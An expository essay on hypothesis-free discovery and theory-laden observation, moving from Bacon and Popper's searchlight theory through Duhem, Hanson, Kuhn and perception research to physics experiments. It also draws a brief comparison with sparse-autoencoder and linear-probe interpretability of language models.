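# Theory-Laden Observation and Hypothesis-Free Discovery, from Popper to the Study of Neural Networks

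## What "hypothesis-free" can mean

Hypothesis-free research begins without a guess about what it will find. Two biologists studying yeast, for example, might both want to know which genes switch on and off as a cell grows and divides. The first suspects one particular gene, so she tracks its messenger RNA, the working copy that a cell makes of a gene in use, through the cell's life. The second has no particular gene in mind, so she measures the messenger RNA of every gene at once and then looks for the ones whose levels rise and fall. This example is only lightly idealised. Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, took it from two real yeast studies published seventeen years apart.

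Philosophers argued about the second way of working long before anyone could measure every gene. In the 1620s the English philosopher Francis Bacon wanted observers to collect facts broadly before they theorised. In the twentieth century Karl Popper reversed the order, so that theorists first work out definite questions and experimenters then try to answer only those. Franklin uses both men as foils but warns that these stock positions may not do justice to either. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, announced "the end of theory", arguing that the abundance of data had made theory unnecessary. Researchers who study neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, now disagree over whether to search inside a network for whatever turns up or to look for something they have named beforehand.

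### Three readings of one word

Franklin splits the theory behind an experiment into two layers. Local theory concerns the particular objects under study, in this case a suspicion about one gene. The theoretical background is general knowledge of the field, for instance that genes act through messenger RNA and that dividing cells pass through stages. A biologist needs this background to know what kinds of things to measure and how, but she cannot predict from it which gene will do what. The second biologist has plenty of background theory and no local theory. When biologists call experiments like hers exploratory, Franklin takes them to mean that the experiments lack local theory, and most uses of "hypothesis-free" make sense on that reading.

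Some people also mean that the researcher has no background theory. Franklin repeats an anecdote about the physicist George Darwin, a son of Charles, who reportedly held that one should occasionally try something crazy, such as blowing a trumpet at the tulips every morning. No botanical theory would lead someone to choose a trumpet over another noise, or tulips over another plant. Another example comes from machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from examples. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) report a view on which modellers process data without regard to what the data are about. On that view, a modeller could predict an illness from columns of numbers without knowing which column holds blood pressure.

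The strictest reading also excludes assumptions in the instrument or the algorithm. The second biologist's instrument is a DNA microarray, a glass slide covered with tiny spots, each holding DNA from one known gene. DNA copied from RNA sticks only to a spot that matches. The slide therefore cannot detect a gene that is missing from the library that supplied the spots, whether or not the biologist started with a guess.

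Algorithms involve a different sort of assumption. Pietsch (2015), in *Aspects of theory-ladenness in data-intensive science*, compares two ways of fitting a curve to data. A researcher who fits the line y = ax + b assumes that the relation between x and y is linear and estimates only a and b. Locally weighted regression doesn't require that assumption. For each prediction, the computer fits a new line, giving nearby data more weight than distant data, so the overall curve can bend with the data. Someone still has to choose how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Pietsch adds that researchers can often make this choice by testing several options on held-out data, and that the predictions often differ little between options.

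Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in the revised *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, reserve "theory" for knowledge of the field under study and exclude ideas that belong to the statistics of learning. An analysis can therefore be free of theory in this sense and still rely on assumptions. For example, a programmer who knows no biology can run locally weighted regression on gene data without any background theory, but her method still assumes a rule for how nearby points count, which is statistical rather than biological.

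Many disputes about hypothesis-free science arise because people switch between these readings. An advocate points to a study that had no local theory and concludes that science can do without theory. A critic replies that the same study needed general biology, a slide of known genes and a statistical procedure, and concludes that a hypothesis directed it all along. Neither conclusion follows. Even careful writing can confuse the readings. *Scientific Research and Big Data*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli, describes the usual picture of data-driven research, in which scientists collect and search large data sets first and form hypotheses afterwards, if at all. On that picture they start from data "without relying on theoretical preconceptions", in contrast to research that tests a hypothesis. But a scientist who isn't testing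 a hypothesis can still have many preconceptions.

Pietsch has more sympathy than most philosophers with the data-driven side. He grants that an entirely theory-free science is absurd, but he thinks the critics' standard reply, that some theory always enters, is too general to explain what has changed. He prefers to ask where theory enters. Researchers need some theory to frame a problem, since they must decide which quantities to record and have reason to think that these include the relevant ones. Pietsch calls this external theory-ladenness. Internal theory-ladenness would mean assuming in advance how those quantities are causally connected. In his terms, the biologist with the microarray relies on theory externally and hardly at all internally.

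Termine and colleagues remarked in their 2024 version that the parties "seem to talk past each other", and some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Andrews (2023), in *The Devil in the Data*, describes machine learning in scientific practice as necessarily theory-laden, whereas Termine and colleagues now hold that building a machine-learning model is mostly indifferent to theory. But Termine and colleagues agree that scientists need theory when they use the model, which brings the two views closer. Hansen and Quinon, whom Termine and colleagues criticise, maintain that even designing a model's architecture takes knowledge of the field. That dispute is about what modellers need to know, so agreeing on vocabulary would not settle it.

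### Finding and testing, choosing and reading

"Hypothesis-free" describes how people arrived at an idea and leaves open whether the idea is true. Philosophers call the way people actually arrive at an idea the context of discovery, and the grounds on which they may accept it the context of justification. They often associate this distinction with Hans Reichenbach, who wrote about it in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, philosophers do not usually treat the two contexts as successive stages. A scientist may alternate between developing an idea and assessing it for years.

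The separation is fairly recent. Bacon thought that gathering facts into tables and refining them by experiment both produced knowledge and justified it. In the nineteenth century, the view spread that an idea's merit does not depend on how someone reached it. The English philosopher William Whewell held that every discovery starts with a "happy thought" that no rule can produce. Many later philosophers agreed and left the study of discovery to psychologists. The second biologist's method is awkward for Whewell's view, because it produces candidate genes by routine. Whether the candidates deserve belief is a separate question, and it matters because among thousands of genes, some will seem to rise and fall in step with the cell by chance.

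Another distinction is between two forms of theory-ladenness, the dependence of observations on the observer's theories. Theories can affect what a scientist chooses to observe or how she interprets what she has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) illustrates the first with a thought experiment from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watch the same stone swing on a string. The Aristotelian thinks of the stone as falling while something holds it back, so he records its weight, the height to which it was raised and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo thinks of it as moving along part of a circle, so he records the length of the string, the angle and the time of each swing. Both could measure without error and still collect different data.

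Observation involves interpretation even when two observers attend to the same thing. A nurse who reads a thermometer assumes, perhaps without thinking about it, that the height of the mercury follows the patient's temperature. A coloured brain scan depends on a much longer chain of inference, from radio signals to oxygen in the blood to the activity of nerve cells, with assumptions at each step. Franklin sets interpretation aside and discusses only the choice of experiments, so her conclusions about exploration apply only to selection. The biologist with the microarray does not select particular genes in advance, but she can interpret its coloured spots only if she accepts an account of how dyed DNA binds to its match.

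### Looking for dogs inside a language model

Researchers face the same choice between one suspect and a general survey when they look inside a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. As the network processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each stage between input and output. Researchers want to know which concepts the activations represent. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a characteristic that an input may or may not have and that people can describe in words. One example is "mentions a dog".

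Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network's activations carry the concept of a dog. She collects texts that mention dogs and texts that do not, labels them, runs them through the network and records the activations. Then she trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text mentions a dog. If the probe works on texts it was not trained on, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. She had to choose the concept before she could start, because she needed it to label the texts.

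She could instead begin with no concept at all. She could look at one unit of the network at a time to see which texts activate it, but a single unit often responds to unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They therefore trained a second, small network on the activations of the first. This network, a sparse autoencoder, converts each list of activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original activations from the longer list. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, penalises the use of many nonzero numbers at once, and involves no labels. The version they focused on turned 512 activations into 4,096 numbers. Each position in the longer list is called a latent,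 and researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept.

The researcher looks for meanings only at this stage. She, or a language model she uses, reads the texts on which a given latent is most active and tries to state what they share. One latent may respond to dogs, for example. In earlier work, Peng, Movva and other colleagues applied the method to news headlines and found latents for protests, economic inequality and cats, none of which they had specified in advance.

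Peng and colleagues describe the difference as whether the concept is an input to the procedure, as with the probe, or an output, as in the open search. Targeted interpretability therefore means looking inside a network for a concept or mechanism named beforehand, and open-ended interpretability means searching without naming one first. These labels describe how a tool is used better than they describe the tool itself. For example, some researchers have used a sparse autoencoder in a targeted way, by picking out the latent that best predicts a concept they chose and then turning it up to steer the network's output.

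The comparison with the two biologists is close but imperfect. Both the microarray and the sparse autoencoder let a researcher survey thousands of things without suspecting any one in particular. But the biologist knows which gene sits on which spot before she begins, whereas a latent has no name until somebody interprets it. A person who searches a network this way therefore has to name the concepts at the end, with whatever vocabulary she brings.

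### Questions still open

People who agree on all these terms can still disagree about three things. The first is whether researchers can avoid assumptions. They can do without a local theory, as the second biologist did, but it is much less clear whether anyone can learn from data with no background theory, or with a method that assumes nothing.

Another question is whether assumptions prevent surprise. The microarray gives some support to both answers, since it cannot detect a gene that its makers left out but can reveal changes in genes that no biologist had suspected. How much an assumption rules out, and whether a researcher could notice the loss, may vary widely between cases.

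The last concerns checking. If the first biologist finds that her gene's activity stays level throughout the cell's life, she knows her guess was wrong. The second biologist, who made no guess that could turn out wrong, has a list of genes, and the researcher with the sparse autoencoder has a latent that seems to respond to dogs. Both still have to work out what result would show that they were mistaken.

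## Popper: no observation without a question

Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science from Vienna, held that nobody can observe anything without first wanting to find something out. Around 1928 he opened a lecture by telling physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. The students asked him what he wanted them to look at. Popper thought the instruction absurd on its own, because an observer needs "a chosen object, a definite task, an interest, a point of view, a problem". He retold the episode in a 1953 Cambridge lecture, which he published in 1957 and reprinted as *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, the first chapter of his book *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963).

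He paired the episode with a story about a man who spent his life writing down everything he could observe and left his notebooks to the Royal Society as evidence from which others might infer general laws. Popper commented that collecting beetles can be useful but collecting observations is not. A beetle collector has at least decided what belongs in the collection, but the man with the notebooks had no way to decide what to leave out, and his heirs could not know what the entries were evidence for.

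Once the students have chosen an object, they still have to describe it. Popper pointed out that descriptive words sort things into kinds, and that this sorting also requires a point of view. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that people report what they observe in the vocabulary of theories they already hold. The physicist Pierre Duhem stressed the effect of theory on reporting before Popper, and the philosophers N. R. Hanson and Thomas Kuhn stressed it after him, but the exchange with the students mainly concerns the choice of what to observe.

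Popper repeated the lesson for years in his introductory course at the London School of Economics. According to *Summary of Popper’s lectures at the LSE*, he discussed John Stuart Mill and the school's founders, the Webbs, in connection with the idea that research starts with collecting material. His own first thesis was that science starts from problems.

### The bucket and the searchlight

Popper opposed what he called the bucket theory of the mind, according to which knowledge accumulates from the senses. He contrasted it with his own view in "The Bucket and the Searchlight", an appendix to his book *Objective Knowledge* (1972). *Popper's Central Idea*, an introduction to his thought, describes the eyes, ears and nose as holes in the bucket through which images, sounds and smells enter. On this theory, a scientist then looks for what these impressions have in common and turns it into general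 statements, which become more secure as more impressions come in.

According to the searchlight theory, observers actively direct their observations with prior expectations, questions and problems, much as someone aims a searchlight at one stretch of ground. Michel ter Hark, who connects the theory with the psychologist Otto Selz in *Searching for the Searchlight Theory*, describes the learning that follows as trial and error, in which a person forms a problem or an expectation, tries several solutions and discards the false ones.

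Popper borrowed a remark from the psychologist David Katz to explain what aims the searchlight. A hungry animal divides its surroundings into edible and inedible things, while a fleeing animal sees escape routes and hiding places. What a scientist observes likewise depends on her theoretical interests, the problem she is trying to solve, her conjectures about it and the background theories she accepts. Popper called this frame of reference her "horizon of expectations". It is much wider than a hypothesis under test and would include the general biology behind the second yeast biologist's survey of every gene.

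### Which came first

A defender of the bucket theory could reply that expectations also come from experience, so the bucket fills first and the searchlight comes later. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, gave the classic account of how this might happen. He argued that no number of past cases can prove what the next will be, and that people expect regularities anyway out of habit, because they have so often seen the same things go together. Popper accepted Hume's argument about proof but rejected his explanation by habit.

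Popper objects that no two events are exactly the same, so one event repeats another only for a creature that already treats the two as alike. He cites a report by F. Bage about puppies that had a lighted cigarette held near their noses. They sniffed once, turned away and would not come back. A few days later they bounded off, sneezing, at the mere sight of a rolled piece of white paper. The puppies treated the paper as a repetition of the cigarette. Popper remarks that what strikes him as a repetition may not strike a spider as one.

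Earlier repetitions cannot explain how the puppies learned to class such objects together, because the puppies must already have treated those repetitions as alike, and so on without end. A few puppies could not establish a general claim about learning, but the argument does not rest on them. It is the strongest part of Popper's case because it depends only on the premise that similarity is always similarity in some respect.

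Popper then asked whether the hypothesis or the observation comes first, and compared this to asking whether the hen or the egg does. He answered that an earlier kind of egg came before the hen, and an earlier kind of hypothesis came before the observation. He granted that observations precede any particular hypothesis, including the observations it is meant to explain. But those observations needed explaining only because they did not fit an earlier frame of expectations. Popper thought that if we go back through more and more primitive theories and myths, we finally reach inborn expectations.

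Popper thought that every organism has inborn responses, some of them adapted to events that have not happened yet. He considered the idea of inborn ideas absurd. A newborn baby "expects" somebody to feed it in the sense that it has such responses. This expectation comes before all experience but can still be wrong, since the parents may abandon the child. Popper thought one of the most important inborn expectations was that of finding regularities. Immanuel Kant had believed that the mind imposes its laws on nature and necessarily succeeds. Popper agreed that we try to impose laws but thought that we often fail, and that in a sufficiently chaotic environment we would find no regularities at all.

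Inborn responses stop the regress, because an unlearned response needs no earlier observation to explain it. But the "earlier kind of hypothesis" where the regress ends is then something that nobody ever thought or stated.

### Surprise, and who sets the questions

People often discover an unconscious expectation only when it fails. Popper's example is a clock whose ticking someone no longer hears, though she may still hear that it has stopped. A visitor who walked in a minute later would notice nothing. On Popper's account, the silence becomes a problem only for someone who expected the ticking to continue, and this leads her to look for an explanation. In the London lectures he described a cycle in which people propose tentative solutions to a problem, eliminate errors through criticism and testing, and then face new problems. Even a surprising observation, which may seem to come out of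 nowhere, therefore depends on an earlier expectation.

Popper was right that surprise requires an expectation, but many discoveries surprise nobody. A surveyor who maps an unknown coast learns where the bays are without having expected them somewhere else. Even when a discovery is surprising, the expectation it violates may be very general. The second biologist might be struck by a gene whose activity rises and falls because she assumed that most genes stay at a steady level. That assumption belongs to her horizon of expectations, but it is not a guess about that particular gene.

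Popper nevertheless wanted experiments to start from something more definite, the questions that theorists give to experimenters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought scientists make observations while working on a problem and select them to test how well a theory solves it.

The eclipse observations of 1919, which impressed Popper as a student, fit this view well. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends light passing close to it, so stars near the sun in the sky should seem to have moved slightly away from it. The sun's glare normally hides such stars, so Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed them during an eclipse. Astronomers could compare the distances between the stars with those in photographs of the same stars taken at night. It is hard to imagine anyone making that comparison without a theorist's question to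 answer.

The division of labour need not make experimenters subordinate to theorists. *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the English version of a book Popper published in German in 1934, begins with a scientist, "whether theorist or experimenter", who puts forward statements and tests them. An experimenter can therefore supply the hypothesis herself. Either way, somebody must have a definite question before the experiment starts.

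An experimenter who attends to one question may also miss whatever doesn't bear on it. Popper wrote that we tend to treat events that do not fit our expectations as "background noise", and that before William Harvey worked out the circulation of the blood in the seventeenth century, most people who dissected hearts saw what they expected to see. Bacon's remedy was to empty the mind of assumptions, but Popper wanted scientists to keep their assumptions and criticise them.

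In the London lectures, Popper told of a scientist who spent a year investigating why the leaves of a certain plant twist to the left in New Zealand and to the right in England. After attending one of Popper's lectures, the scientist checked and found that the leaves in New Zealand also twisted to the right. The story supports Popper's view that a question can contain an untested assumption. It also suggests that a scientist may need to observe things that his question does not cover.

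### An interest without a hypothesis

If Popper had told his Vienna students to write down when each tram passed the window, they would have had an object and a task, and could have done it without any guess about trams. Some items on Popper's own list of what observation needs, such as a task or an interest, need not involve a hypothesis. The exchange therefore supports the claim that observation is selective, but not the stronger claim that a specific, testable hypothesis must come first.

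Popper argued that even an induction machine depends on its makers' assumptions. He imagined one in a very simple world of sequences of coloured counters, where it finds the laws by which one colour follows another by registering repetitions. He had no doubt that someone could build it, and he saw that it might seem to refute him, since it appears to get laws from repetition alone. He answered that its makers must decide beforehand what its world consists of, which things count as alike, and what kinds of law it can find.

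The answer is correct, but the makers do not have to guess which law holds. If they design the machine to find rules about which colour follows which, they assume that the order of colours matters, but the machine can find that red follows blue. In Franklin's terms for experiments, they need something like background theory but not a local theory.

Popper's best reply is that such a search yields only candidate hypotheses. He held that an observation supports a theory only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute the theory, with prior agreement on which results would count as a refutation. A hypothesis must therefore come before any observation that counts as evidence for it, though other observations may come before the hypothesis. This claim is weaker than the one about the students, and much more useful for judging the results of a search.

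He could also reply that an expectation already is a hypothesis. In the passage on the hen and the egg he moves within one sentence from "a frame of expectations" to "a frame of theories". *A World of Propensities* (2013), a sympathetic essay on his theory of knowledge, treats expectations as unconscious hypotheses that precede observation both logically and psychologically. Expectations do resemble theories in an important way, since both can be wrong. The baby may starve, and the stars might not have shifted. Popper compared Einstein to the amoeba because both proceed by trial and error, but Einstein consciously looks for his errors and designs tests to expose them.

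But that difference matters here, because astronomers could say before the eclipse which photographs would count against Einstein, whereas the baby cannot state its expectation, let alone set out a test for it. An interest is even less like a theory, because wanting to know about trams is neither true nor false. Popper might answer that interests bring expectations with them, since an animal that sorts things into edible and inedible expects the edible ones to feed it. That is plausible, but it stretches "hypothesis" to cover every disposition that could lead a creature astray. Someone who calls the microarray study hypothesis-free only means that the biologist had not guessed which genes would change, and can accept everything Popper says about dispositions. His arguments show that all observers have expectations, but not that they all have testable hypotheses, which is what he needs to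 show if experimenters are to wait for theorists' questions.

### If discovery has no logic

It is also unclear why Popper should care whether a hypothesis comes before or after the data. In the opening chapter of his 1934 book he too separated discovery from justification, and assigned only the logical examination of ideas to the logic of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he approvingly cited Einstein's view that no logical path leads to the highest laws of physics, which scientists reach only by intuition. He told his London students that there was no recipe for finding solutions, and that they should just have ideas and criticise them. If so, a hypothesis that someone forms while reading through microarray data should be as respectable as one she formed before seeing the data.

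Popper largely accepted this. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* he said that his treatment of the logical problem of induction was independent of all psychological considerations. He told listeners who did not insist that people actually make inductions that they could forget the story of puppies and babies and keep only Hume's criticism of induction and the principle that a scientific theory must be refutable. His philosophy of science therefore does not depend on the lecture to the physics students.

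Popper would still have said that expectations come first as a matter of logic, not merely because of how people come by their ideas. His logical argument about repetition applies to any learner, including the machine with the coloured counters. He also had reason to press the point against believers in induction, because he thought many scientists believed that only a method starting from observation separates science from pseudo-science. Astrologers had a mass of observations too, so starting from observation could not be what makes a theory scientific.

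On Popper's view, order does matter in testing. In 1919 he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Popper asked how he could be so sure, and Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. He objected that Adler had interpreted each case by the theory and then counted it as confirmation, when no case could have counted against the theory.

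The second biologist can draw her candidate genes from the microarray without breaking Popper's rules, but she would repeat Adler's mistake if she then counted the same readings as a test of those candidates. To test a candidate, she has to say which new result would rule it out and then try to get that result.

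## How far theory shapes what scientists observe

Popper's searchlight was about where an observer looks. Other philosophers thought that theory also affects what happens once she is looking, and they called observation theory-laden for several reasons. Duhem held that a physicist cannot read an instrument without theory. Hanson and Kuhn argued that theory affects perception, so that two people with good eyesight may see different things in the same place. Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend added that the words in an observation report take their meaning from a theory. Many authors also agree with Popper that theory guides scientists' choice of which data to collect, and add that it guides what they do with the data afterwards. A person can accept any one of these four theses and reject the rest.

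### Reading an instrument

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), Duhem describes a man measuring the electrical resistance of a coil in a laboratory. As the man pushes a metal rod into a series of small holes, an iron bar carrying a mirror swings, and he follows the spot of light that the mirror throws along a ruler. A visitor might think he is studying how iron bars swing until she asks him what he is doing.

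Anyone could report the moving spot, but to infer a resistance from it, the physicist needs a theory of how currents deflect magnets and a law that connects current with resistance. Duhem's *Logical examination of physical theory*, which appeared in English in 1990, describes an experiment in physics as precise observation accompanied by an interpretation that replaces what the observer senses with abstract symbols.

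In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem discusses a rule many experimenters favored, that scientists should set theory aside while they observe. He thought a physiologist could follow it but a physicist could not, because a physicist needs theory to adjust an instrument or interpret a reading. A physiologist who uses a thermometer also relies on theory, but on the physicist's theory, not the one he is testing. That difference matters a good deal for whether the test is circular. Duhem's thesis about instruments is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that theory changes how a physicist sees the spot of light on an instrument's scale.

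### Tycho and Kepler at sunrise

Hanson thought theory shaped even what scientists see. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1965; first published 1958), he imagined two astronomers on a hill at dawn: Johannes Kepler, who believes the earth moves around a fixed sun, and Tycho Brahe, who believes the sun moves around a fixed earth. Hanson asked whether they see the same thing in the east.

Hanson rejected the idea that the two men see the same thing and then interpret it differently. He accepted that the same light enters their eyes and forms similar images there, that both are aware of a yellow-white disc between patches of green and blue, and that their sketches of it could match exactly. But a line drawing of a cube can look like a box from above and then, suddenly, like a box from below. The lines stay the same, but their organisation changes for the viewer, without her first taking in a pattern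 and then interpreting it. Hanson thought that knowledge can organise a scene in the same way, and concluded that "there is more to seeing than meets the eyeball".

The reversing cube flips even when the viewer's beliefs do not change, so it does not show that a theory determines which way a pattern looks. Hanson admitted that the sun is not a reversible figure. He also granted that there is always a prior sense in which Tycho and Kepler see the same thing. That sense may be all that a test requires, since they could agree on the minute the sun's disc appeared and on its place along the horizon.

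In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn drew on an experiment reported in *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949). Bruner and Postman showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each, one at a time. Between one and four of the five were trick cards, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. The psychologists showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, stopping once the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

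The students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds on average and trick cards at 114. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised all the normal cards, but at one second they still got about one trick card in ten wrong. Before they recognised a trick card, they tended to fit it to the cards they knew. All but one mistook a trick card for a normal one at least once, for instance by calling a red six of spades the six of hearts. Half reported compromise colours for the red trick cards, such as purple or rusty black. Sixteen became confused, and one said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

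Kuhn inferred that things look different to people with different concepts. He extended this to scientists who work in rival paradigms, his word for the theories, methods and model problems that a scientific community shares. But the students quickly learned to recognise trick cards. Those whose first card was a trick card needed 360 milliseconds, those who had already recognised one needed 230, and those who had recognised two or three needed 84. (These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 114, but the trend is clear.) In most cases, expectation delayed recognition by only a fraction of a second. Scientists can usually look for longer than that, and the students' expectations came from handling cards, not from a theory. The result may also be less secure than its fame suggests. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a public register of replications,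 lists a single attempt, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. Horner and Tung thought their findings did not fit the idea that people resist incongruities.

### Do beliefs change how things look?

The card experiment also leaves it unclear whether the students saw a six of hearts or merely guessed one from a glimpse. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs have little effect on perception itself. In *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) he relied on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines have the same length but one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. The line with the tails looks longer, even to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal.

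Fodor concluded that the visual system cannot draw on everything a person believes. He accepted that it relies on assumptions of its own, but thought these were the same in everyone. Two scientists with opposing theories would then still share a way of seeing, which they could use to settle their dispute.

Paul Churchland replied in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988) that long training can change perception. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down blunder about at first but manage well after a week or two. He also argued that shared assumptions aren't necessarily neutral, because everyone's visual system could make the same mistake. Fodor answered that learning physics has no comparable effect. He argued that the brain has to keep adjusting vision to movement as the body grows, so people's ability to adapt to lenses is unsurprising and doesn't show that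 believing a new theory would change what they see.

Fodor has the stronger argument about whether beliefs can quickly change what people see, and Churchland is right that agreement among observers does not guarantee truth. Researchers also dispute whether slow learning produces the Müller-Lyer illusion. McCauley and Henrich argued in 2006, from older cross-cultural studies, that the illusion is much weaker in some societies than in others. Amir and Firestone challenged their argument in 2025, partly because some animals are also subject to the illusion.

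Many psychologists have reported that beliefs and desires quickly affect perception. In one study, people who wore a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed this literature in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) and argued that none of it established a change in what people see. Volunteers may, for example, guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly. When Frank Durgin and colleagues told volunteers that the backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles, its effect on the estimates disappeared.

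Another of Firestone and Scholl's arguments is named after El Greco, the painter whose elongated figures some people blamed on bad eyesight. If his eyes had stretched everything, they would have stretched the canvas too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Other psychologists had found that people who recalled a misdeed rated the room they were in as darker than did people who recalled a good deed. Firestone and Scholl repeated the study but asked volunteers to match the room to one of several grey patches. If guilt darkened vision, it would darken the patches too, and the difference between the groups should vanish. The difference persisted, so it probably came from how people answered rather than how the room looked.

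Critics thought Firestone and Scholl had defined perception too narrowly. In a commentary published with their article, Gary Lupyan objected that explaining an effect by attention does not show that perception stayed the same, because knowledge may change perception through attention. He and Emily Ward had found that hearing the word for an object helps people detect a picture of it that the experimenters had suppressed from awareness. Firestone and Scholl thought shifting attention was more like moving one's eyes, which changes what the visual system receives but not how it works. This part of the dispute is partly about what to call perception, so more experiments may not settle it.

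Older evidence supports Lupyan without depending on the definition of attention. Bruner and Postman cite work by Karl Duncker, who in 1939 cut a leaf and a donkey from the same green felt and lit both with hidden red light. His subjects matched the colour of each on a wheel with a green sector, using 60 degrees of green for the leaf but only 39 for the donkey. Even if they really saw a greener leaf, they had learned the colour of leaves from long familiarity, which is quite different from holding a theory like Kepler's about the sun.

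Scientists can guard against the effects of expectation without knowing whether it acts on the eyes or on the judgement. In the 1920s Hans Pettersson's assistants reported faint flashes on a screen, which they took for particles from disintegrating atoms, while Ernest Rutherford's observers saw no such flashes from the same elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and operated the apparatus. Without telling the assistants, he sometimes set it so that no particle could reach the screen. They still reported flashes at nearly the same rate, so both laboratories could accept that the reports were not reliable evidence of particles.

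### What scientists look for and what they keep

Scientists sometimes see something accurately but disregard it because they expect something else. From 1875 the physicist Arthur Worthington studied the splashes of falling drops by lighting them with a flash and drawing the afterimage. His drawings showed neat, symmetrical crowns. When he turned to photography in 1894, he found irregular splashes. He went back to his old drawings and discovered that he had drawn irregular splashes too, but had dismissed them as accidents because he was looking for the ideal splash.

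Theory can also determine what an instrument records. *The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment* (2015), by the physicist Allan Franklin (not the Franklin who wrote about the yeast studies), describes a case from Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory. Experimenters there planned to fire neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with anything, at a target. In the known kind of interaction, a neutrino goes in and a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, comes out, so they designed the detector to record an event only when a muon appeared. Theorists then told them of a new theory that predicted neutral currents, interactions in which a neutrino goes in and a neutrino comes out, with no muon. The original design could not have detected these. The experimenters changed it in time and became one of the groups that discovered neutral currents.

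Experimenters can also record a result and then not follow it up. In 1928 Richard Cox and colleagues bounced electrons off heavy nuclei twice and found that more of them went to one side than to the other. At the time no theory made a difference between left and right seem important. Neville Mott soon predicted a different asymmetry, between forward and backward, and experimenters looked for that one throughout the 1930s. Only one of Cox's graduate students tried to repeat his result. In 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues showed that a radioactive decay can distinguish left from right, which overturned a basic principle of physics. In hindsight, Cox's electrons had shown the same thing. Allan Franklin notes that the later experimenters would probably have missed the effect even if they had looked for it, because they had switched to a different source of electrons, for stronger beams rather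 than for any theoretical reason.

Selection is the best-documented part of the case for theory-ladenness, and at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, it has become unavoidable. Allan Franklin puts the rate at about 800 million proton collisions a second, but the detectors could store only about a hundred events a second. Electronics and software permanently discard the rest within moments. Physicists choose the rules for what to keep on the assumption that new physics will produce heavy particles whose fragments fly out sideways with high momentum. They check the rules on known heavy particles and save a small unfiltered sample, but they may well miss new physics that does not resemble the old.

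### Testing a theory with its own help

If theory enters at so many points, scientists may seem to test a theory with evidence that already assumes it. Allan Franklin's simplest example is someone who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when they warm up, though the thermometer works only because mercury expands. She can avoid the circularity by calibrating it against a gas thermometer, which keeps a gas at constant volume and measures its pressure. Kosso (1998) generalizes this reply in *Observation*. Perhaps every observation depends on some theory, but it need not be the theory under test, and that independence can break the circle. Duhem's physiologist, for example, uses a thermometer that depends on a different theory from the one being tested.

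Even an experimenter who does rely on the theory under test can get an unwelcome answer. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels at a fixed speed through a medium they called the aether. The earth would have to move through the aether too, and Albert Michelson built an apparatus to measure how fast. It split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, reflected them back and recombined them into a pattern of bright and dark fringes. Let L be the length of each arm, v the earth's speed and c the speed of light. According to the aether theory, the round trip along the direction of motion takes

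(2L/c) × 1/(1 − v²/c²),

and the round trip across it takes

(2L/c) × 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Since v is much smaller than c, the first beam falls behind by about Lv²/c². Turning the apparatus through a right angle swaps the arms, so the fringes should shift by an amount corresponding to 2Lv²/c². When Michelson and Edward Morley did the experiment in 1887, L was about 11 metres and v²/c² about one part in a hundred million. With the light they used, they expected a shift of about 0.4 of a fringe. They found less than a twentieth of that.

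Every step in the calculation depends on the aether theory, and without it nobody would have used the fringes to measure the earth's speed. But the theory determined only how the fringes should behave if it were true, and did not affect how they actually behaved.

Ronald Laymon found a subtler way that theory entered the same experiment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To save the aether, Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald proposed that objects shrink slightly along their direction of motion, by just enough to cancel the delay. Michelson had assumed no shrinkage when he determined the length of the arms, L. But shrinkage would change L by only about five parts in a billion, so including it in that step would have made no practical difference to the predicted shift. Morley and Dayton Miller could therefore later test for shrinkage while still ignoring it when they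 determined L.

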